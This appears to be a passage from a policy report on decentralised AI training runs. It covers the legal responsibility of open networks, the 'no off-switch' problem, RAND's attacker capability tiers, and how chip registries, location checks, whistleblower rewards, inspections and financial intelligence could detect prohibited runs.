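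These comparisons suggest that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger. Sevilla writes that growth could continue at its current rate for 3 to 6 years, but at 20-fold a year, the networks would reach the lower limit in 16 months and the upper limit in under three years. The shorter times strengthen Sevilla's conclusion that decentralised runs are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, because the networks would run out of chips or money sooner.

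So far, 2026 has fallen well short of the trend. Another year of 20-fold growth would have produced a run of between 6 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, depending on whether the count starts from Consilience or from Covenant-72B, but nothing close to that size has appeared. Covenant-72B was already in progress when Sevilla wrote; Templar's *checkpoint one* gives its launch date as 12 September 2025. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computation behind Grok 4, and if the frontier is now near 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the gap has widened to about 10,000-fold. One slow year is weak evidence of a lasting change, because a single large project could restore the trend.

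Pluralis turned people away, so a shortage of willing contributors does not explain its slowdown. It limited the run to 60 outside machines at a time. It also made newcomers queue, because a sudden rush of them can destabilise the network. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, 404 of which never got in. Even with all of them admitted, the run would have been tiny by frontier standards.

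Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left the Bittensor network in April 2026 after a quarrel. Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, known online as Const, then promised a trillion-parameter model, according to TAO Daily's *teutonic is live*. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) gives a schedule of roughly four weeks. Meeting it would require nearly 7,000 H100s, about 20 times the computing power of Covenant's 20 contributors, if every parameter were active and the model were trained on only as much text as Covenant-72B. The project's first model had 0.9 billion parameters.

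Forecasts of what is technically possible have been more accurate. Clark (2025) predicted in April that somebody would use distributed training to train a model with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December. Covenant-72B was under way by then but not finished.

### Who is responsible for an open run

None of these runs reached the thresholds in current law. Covenant-72B used about 5 percent of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk and 0.5 percent of California's threshold. If 20-fold annual growth resumed from that level, an open run would pass the EU's threshold in about a year, and a regulator would then need someone it could hold responsible for following the rules.

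Under the EU AI Act, a model's provider is the person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. In today's networks, Covenant AI and Pluralis are obvious candidates, because each designed the model, chose the data, ran essential parts of the system and published under its own name. Contributors supplied chips but had little say in what the chips were training.

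A network that started from anonymous code and chose its model by a vote of its members would be a harder case. The programmers might have left before training began, and no contributor would have developed more than a small part of the model. A website that hosted the finished weights would only be distributing them. The Act also covers only commercial supply, so a hobby group that gave its model away might argue that the Act does not apply. Paying contributors in tradable tokens would weaken that argument.

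California's SB 53 would have less effect because only large developers face its fines. A volunteer network with no revenue could therefore break the law without being fined.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would cover these networks much sooner. INTELLECT-1, Consilience, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B all exceeded 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which the draft would require approval. Each Covenant contributor would also have had to register a cluster, because eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s and the limit is 16. A Pluralis contributor with one gaming card would be far below that limit, but the draft would count the whole network as one cluster, and somebody would again have to register it on the network's behalf.

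Steeves' new Bittensor project could make even the total computation hard to establish. Participants compete to submit the best model, and whoever is in the lead receives all the rewards until someone beats them. If challengers start from the leader's model, the computation builds up across successive participants who never worked together, and perhaps none of them knows the total.

Courts have faced similar questions about cryptocurrency networks. In 2023 a federal court in California ruled against Ooki DAO, a trading platform governed by its token holders' votes. Nobody appeared in court to defend it, but the judge treated the group as an association that could be sued, imposed a penalty of about $640,000 and ordered its website to close. In 2024 an appeals court found that the US Treasury could not sanction parts of Tornado Cash, a service for concealing cryptocurrency payments, because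 nobody could own or change their software. A court may therefore be able to punish an organised group but have no power over software that runs by itself. Training software is less independent than Tornado Cash because it needs expensive chips that someone owns.

If investigators find the chips used for a hidden training run, a court can punish the run's owner. When a network has no owner, the authorities may see the model's size and the number of machines on a public dashboard and still not know whom to order to stop. Satellites, electricity records and chip tracking cannot solve that problem. A legislature could solve much of it by naming a responsible party in advance, such as whoever controls admission to the network, pays the contributors or publishes the weights. But strict liability might lead developers who now work openly to become anonymous, which would leave regulators with a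 network that was hidden as well as ownerless.

### What a regulator could order stopped

Kryś and colleagues call the difficulty of shutting down a fully decentralised network the "no off-switch" problem. It applies to running a model as well as training it. Anyone can copy an openly released model, but running it for many users takes a large cluster that a government can find. A peer-to-peer network might serve those users without such a cluster. Researchers in the field, including Alexander Long of Pluralis, know of the problem but have no clear solution. Long wrote about it in 2024 and later co-wrote the Agora report.

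Pluralis' network kept working when individual machines failed. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, and after a mass departure the training error recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. In separate tests, the team cut off up to five contributors while they were sending updates, and the remaining machines received over 90 percent of the data they needed. Police who seized contributors' computers one at a time would therefore have done little to stop the training.

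An authority could have stopped the run at once by ordering Pluralis to shut it down. No machine could join without approval from a server the company operated, and each approval expired unless the server renewed it. Pluralis also ran the machines that held the model's first and last stages, and could have switched them off. It kept records of contributors' accounts and machines, so an authority could have found out who took part. But the code is public, and somebody with a saved copy of the model could restart the run with a different admission server.

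Covenant-72B depended on a validator to choose which contributions to use and on storage from one American company, Cloudflare. A government could have ordered either to stop. It could also have targeted the rewards, since few people would spend $1,200 a day on chips if they didn't expect to be paid.

Even the blockchain may be under one person's control. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of controlling the three-person group that approves network upgrades, and called the arrangement "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare also said Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves denied having that power and said his token sales had affected the payments in the same way any investor's would. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant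 AI exit* (2026) notes that he did not answer the claim about upgrades. If Dare is right, a government could regulate much of Bittensor by pressuring one person.

Future networks may not have these weak points. Pluralis wants to train models whose complete weights no participant can extract, so that the model works only inside the network. This would prevent a criminal group from downloading a copy, but it would also prevent any participant from handing the model over to an authority or deleting it. Pluralis-8B may not have met this goal, because the company's services saved copies of the stages during training and could presumably have combined them into the complete model.

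### The case for open networks

Supporters of decentralised training worry that a few companies will control advanced AI. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, argue that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier", and that small machines should be able to contribute without depending on a large cloud company. Their system is far from doing this at scale, since its main shared training test used six chips in one machine. Still, if leading companies stopped releasing open models, volunteer networks might be one of the few remaining sources of new ones.

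Decentralised training could also use data that people will not give to an AI company. Hospitals, for example, could train a shared model on patient records without the records leaving their buildings. Kryś and colleagues think such private data may give decentralised training an advantage over conventional training. Countries could also train a shared model while keeping their data at home.

The existing networks have spread power less than their supporters hope. Pluralis decides who may join its run, and most people cannot afford the hardware for Covenant's. A model that works only inside its network would belong to its contributors, but outsiders would have to accept the network's terms. Marin uses a single cluster, yet it gives the public more insight into its training than most companies do. But it depends on a gift from the family foundation of the man who runs the world's leading AI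 chip company, and a volunteer network would not need such a patron.

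## How the actors rank by capability, and which safeguards stop them

A volunteer network, a ransomware gang and the Chinese government could each spread a training run over many sites, but they differ enormously in money, staff and legal protection. RAND, an American research organisation, devised a scale for comparing such actors in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on protecting AI models from theft. The scale's five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, describe how much an attacker can put into one operation.

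### RAND's five tiers

An OC1 operation is roughly what one person with limited security expertise could do in several days with up to $1,000 and no existing infrastructure. Many hobbyist hackers are at this level. At OC2, a capable professional works alone for several weeks with up to $10,000 and some hacking infrastructure.

An OC3 operation has ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million and major attack infrastructure. RAND puts famous criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies in this category, along with insiders such as disgruntled employees, who have less money and expertise but already have access to sensitive material.

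The top two tiers, OC4 and OC5, assume state backing. An OC4 operation has 100 people from several professions, a year to work and a budget of up to $10 million. It also has legal cover and can intercept communications. An OC5 operation has 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Only the most capable states run OC5 operations, and only for their highest priorities.

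Each tier includes the abilities of those below it, and the tiers divide a continuum of capability. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They agreed more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than about OC4 and OC5, so the scale is least certain for states.

Each budget covers one operation, not an actor's whole wealth. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At the full $10 million each, 100 of them would cost as much as one OC5 operation. A ransomware gang that takes in over $100 million a year can still belong in OC3, because it doesn't spend all of that on one victim.

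### What the tiers miss about training

An actor could spend its budget on training a model instead of stealing one. At October's rental price, OC2's budget would pay for less than the 10^22 FLOP at which the treaty draft would require approval. OC3's $1 million would pay for about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the amount at which the draft would ban training. OC4's $10 million would pay for about half the EU's threshold, and OC5's $1 billion would pay for slightly more computation than Grok 4's training run used. These figures assume that each actor spends its whole budget on renting chips and finds someone willing to rent to it.

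Secrecy also helps with both stealing and training a model. A group that already vets its members and hides its payments could do the same for a training run. Legal cover helps a state even more when it trains a model than when it steals one. RAND mostly considered a foreign state secretly stealing from a company, whereas a state that trains at home controls the local police, courts and borders. The state's tier probably understates this advantage.

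The tiers do not measure access to chips or electricity, or the ability to keep a large cluster running. A thief can copy a model from a laptop in another country, and try somewhere else if one break-in fails. A large training run needs hundreds or thousands of chips drawing power day and night for months, which gives the authorities time to find them. Training also takes different skills from theft, and an expert at breaking into networks may never have trained a model.

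RAND warns that the cost of one attack understates a state's investment, because the state can reuse its tools and staff. Similarly, the cost of one training run understates a chip owner's investment, because the owner can reuse the chips for the next run.

Skill at theft can still reduce the number of chips an actor needs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's tiers to the theft of training methods. It reports progress of about threefold a year, so a spy agency that stole a year's worth of unpublished improvements might get the same result with a third of the chips. That could help a state under export controls more than distributed training would.

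### Where each actor belongs

The table gives each actor's tier for a training run, which can differ from its tier for theft.

| Actor | Access to chips | Oversight it faces | Motive to evade | Tier | Does distribution add to what it could do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The most of any country | Its own legislature and inspectors | Little without a treaty | OC5 | Only under a treaty with effective inspections |
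| China | Millions, but fewer than it wants | US export controls, including on rented chips | Matching the largest American runs | OC5 | Yes, for chips rented from several providers; for hiding, only under a treaty |
| Russia, Iran, North Korea | Smuggled or rented, in limited numbers | Export controls and sanctions | Getting any large model of their own | OC4 | Somewhat, by combining scattered chips |
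| Large AI firms | Very good | EU and state reporting duties | Weak today, strong under a cap | OC5 resources without legal cover | Yes, for finding electricity; little for hiding |
| Smaller companies | Rented | Cloud providers' checks | Weak today, strong under the treaty draft | OC3 to OC4 | Yes, by keeping each provider's share small |
| Rich armed and criminal groups | Grey market or front companies | Police, sanctions and intelligence services | Weak while good open models exist | OC3, or a little above | Only if they cannot get enough chips in one place |
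| Botnet operators | Hijacked computers | Police and security companies | Weak, because other uses pay better | OC3 | They cannot train without it, but the results would be poor |
| Small extremist cells | Almost none | Police | Weak | OC1 to OC2 | No |
| Volunteer networks | Members' own or rented chips | Very little today | Mostly none; they work openly | OC3 resources without secrecy | Yes, they depend on it |

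The United States and China have both the intelligence services and the chips for OC5. RAND cites a former FBI director's suggestion that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Russia might reach OC5 in an attack on a foreign network, but it ranks lower for training because it is short of chips. North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on cyber operations, so an OC5 operation would take more than a year of that budget. Iran and North Korea could each spend more than OC4's $10 million on a top-priority run but would still lack a dependable chip supply.

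Large AI firms do not fit the scale well, because RAND designed it to describe their attackers. The largest firms can spend far more than $1 billion and employ thousands of specialists, but a court can order them to open their records.

RAND places well-resourced criminal and terrorist groups in OC3. The Islamic State at its peak probably ranked somewhat higher. Two percent of its 2014 revenue would have been up to $38 million, nearly four times OC4's budget, and it had its own territory and police. But it lacked the technical workforce and infrastructure that OC4 also requires. A small cell would have at most OC2's budget, and few cells have a professional hacker.

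The operators of the largest botnets rank in OC3 because a botnet is itself major attack infrastructure. Renting the computation behind Covenant-72B, the largest finished volunteer run, would cost about $900,000, which is also within OC3's budget. For the volunteer network, the OC3 rating describes only its resources, because its members made no attempt to hide.

### Chip registries and location checks

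Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which data centre operators report which chips they own, where those chips are, and every transfer. Inspectors check a random sample, and cameras help show that no chips have left. New chips are the easiest to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart think governments with enough political will could set up a registry in under a year, but locating the millions of chips already in use would be difficult.

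A registry would seriously hinder a private group that wanted to buy chips. The seller would have to explain where the chips went, and investigators could trace missing ones to their last registered owner. Stolen computing power would be harder to detect, because a chip in a hijacked cloud machine stays where its owner registered it.

A state can order a company to hand over chips and then help it falsify the records. China can also make its own chips, so foreign export rules alone cannot bring all its chips into a registry. Registering them all would require a treaty that lets inspectors visit Chinese factories.

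Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip signals and time its replies to calculate the farthest it could be from each server. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, but an actor that extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart expect that developing a version secure against the most capable states would take at least two years.

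Non-state actors might also defeat such checks. Baker and colleagues found several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets had broken security features made by leading companies. But people with the right skills are scarce. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A state can train specialists or order existing ones to help, while a criminal group has to find someone willing to take the risk.

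A registry would cover almost all of a large firm's chips but not show what the firm was doing with them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres log their jobs and that a verifier rerun some of them in a separate data centre that both sides trust. They also propose limiting how much data can leave each group of chips, so that the chips could be used to answer users' questions but not for distributed training. Low-communication training makes it harder to set a useful limit, and they expect the limit would have to change as training methods improve.

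Volunteers with gaming computers would mostly escape a registry of data-centre chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that if thousands of consumer devices could carry out a prohibited run, verification methods based on AI chips would be much weaker. Registering every gaming card would be very intrusive, so a government would do better to watch the people who organise the network.

### Whistleblower rewards

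Rahman rated both registries and whistleblower schemes as more effective against non-state evaders than against states. This is partly because a state has more ways to stop people from talking. It can select staff for loyalty, monitor their phones, refuse to let them travel and punish their families.

Baker and colleagues list the people who might know about a hidden cluster as those who build and run it, the officials who ordered it, and finance and legal staff. The engineering alone can involve hundreds of people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. A state could reduce the risk of a leak by telling most of them only what their job required.

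A treaty could make staff harder to silence. Baker and colleagues suggest that each state regularly send relevant employees to an office the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that whistleblowers would not stand out. Employees could compare what they knew with their employer's declarations, and those who reported a violation could receive money or asylum. A state might still leave the staff of a secret project off its list of relevant employees. The verifier could check research publications and social media for missing names, but Baker and colleagues are not sure that these measures would overcome a determined effort to keep people loyal and uninformed.

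Criminal and armed groups threaten informers too, but a member who reaches another country can ask the police there for protection. A company has even less control over its staff, who can resign and find work elsewhere.

The size of a reward often depends on the fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information brings in, and reported awards of about $600 million in 2023. If California used the same formula, a $1 million fine under SB 53 would earn a whistleblower at most $300,000, or about a year's pay for an AI engineer, which is a small reward for risking a career. A share of the EU's much larger fines would be more tempting. A government can't expect to collect a fine from a terrorist group, so it would have to fund the reward itself, as the United States did in the LockBit case.

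Rewards would add little against today's volunteer networks, because anyone can already see how many machines are taking part. Rewards will become less useful against other actors if AI systems take over more of the engineering, because a secret project would then need fewer specialists who understood what the chips were for. It would still need people to build and maintain the data centres.

### Challenge inspections

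A company or gang that rents a building in a functioning state cannot lawfully turn away police with a search warrant. An armed group that controls territory can keep the police out, but doing so risks a military attack. If the site is in a compute haven, a search requires the consent of the government there.

A state can refuse or delay an inspection. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could treat refusal as a sign of cheating, as nuclear agreements do, or make refusal itself a violation. Other countries would still have to act on the refusal. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect two suspected nuclear sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

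Before imposing heavy penalties, the verifier could ask for an explanation, request closer monitoring or demand that the state temporarily switch off certain clusters. These steps all need some cooperation from the state, so they are most useful when it wants the agreement to survive. The United States and China would be especially hard to punish, because few countries could afford to cut economic ties with either.

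Distributed training makes each inspection less conclusive, because a search of one site leaves the others running. Police who find part of a private group's network can seize its records, question the people there and follow the payments to other sites. But foreign inspectors cannot arrest a state's employees, and the state may move the chips at its other sites as soon as the first inspection begins. Inspectors who suspect more than one site would therefore do better to visit several at once.

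For large firms, inspections during construction may be more useful than surprise visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear plants match their declared designs and have no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks on data centres. Such checks would make it harder to hide an extra cluster in a declared building, but would not reveal a prohibited job running on declared chips.

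Searching the homes of hundreds of volunteers would be slow and politically difficult. An order to the network's organisers would work better, if the network has any that the authority can reach.

### Financial intelligence

A private group has to buy equipment, hire staff and use banks under laws it doesn't make. Banks in most countries must identify their customers and report suspicious payments, so even a rich group needs front companies and intermediaries to acquire chips, and any of these may keep records or cooperate with the police. A botnet operator avoids this problem by stealing computing power, and leaves few payments for investigators to follow until the botnet starts earning money.

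A state can hide its spending on a domestic project by using a secret budget and banks it controls. Chip purchases abroad are much harder to hide because foreign sellers and banks keep their own records. Financial intelligence is therefore a bigger threat to Iran or North Korea than to the United States, which can buy chips at home.

Large firms publish accounts, but one hidden run might barely change the totals. Renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 0.2 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An auditor would be more likely to notice an implausible explanation for a much larger sum. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. A firm could forge documents to support such a claim, but the accountants who helped might also become whistleblowers.

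Volunteer networks that pay contributors in cryptocurrency leave a public record of the payments. That record can help authorities find the people who fund or control a network, even when the contributors use false names.

### How strong the safeguards need to be

Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a careful cheat will look for the easiest way to evade it. A state facing strict checks on new chips could use older, unregistered ones, while a large firm might hide prohibited work on its declared chips. Combining several safeguards leaves fewer gaps, partly because defeating one can expose an actor to another. For instance, a state that tampered with location checks would need specialists, who might later reveal the tampering.

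The monitoring system is designed for training runs that use thousands of advanced chips for months. A 90-day run at the treaty draft's limit needs only 320 H100s, so armed and criminal groups could attempt prohibited runs with fewer chips than the system is designed for. Ordinary policing and financial investigation would probably work better against these groups than monitoring devices in large data centres.

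Scher and Thiergart base their standard on OC5. They assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating, and want safeguards that make a prohibited run take, for example, more than 100 times as long. Much weaker safeguards would deter a poorer actor. For example, 2 percent of the ransomware gang BlackCat's yearly income would have covered a 10^24 FLOP run at $1.9 million, but not if safeguards had doubled the price. The extra $1.9 million would hardly matter to a major power.
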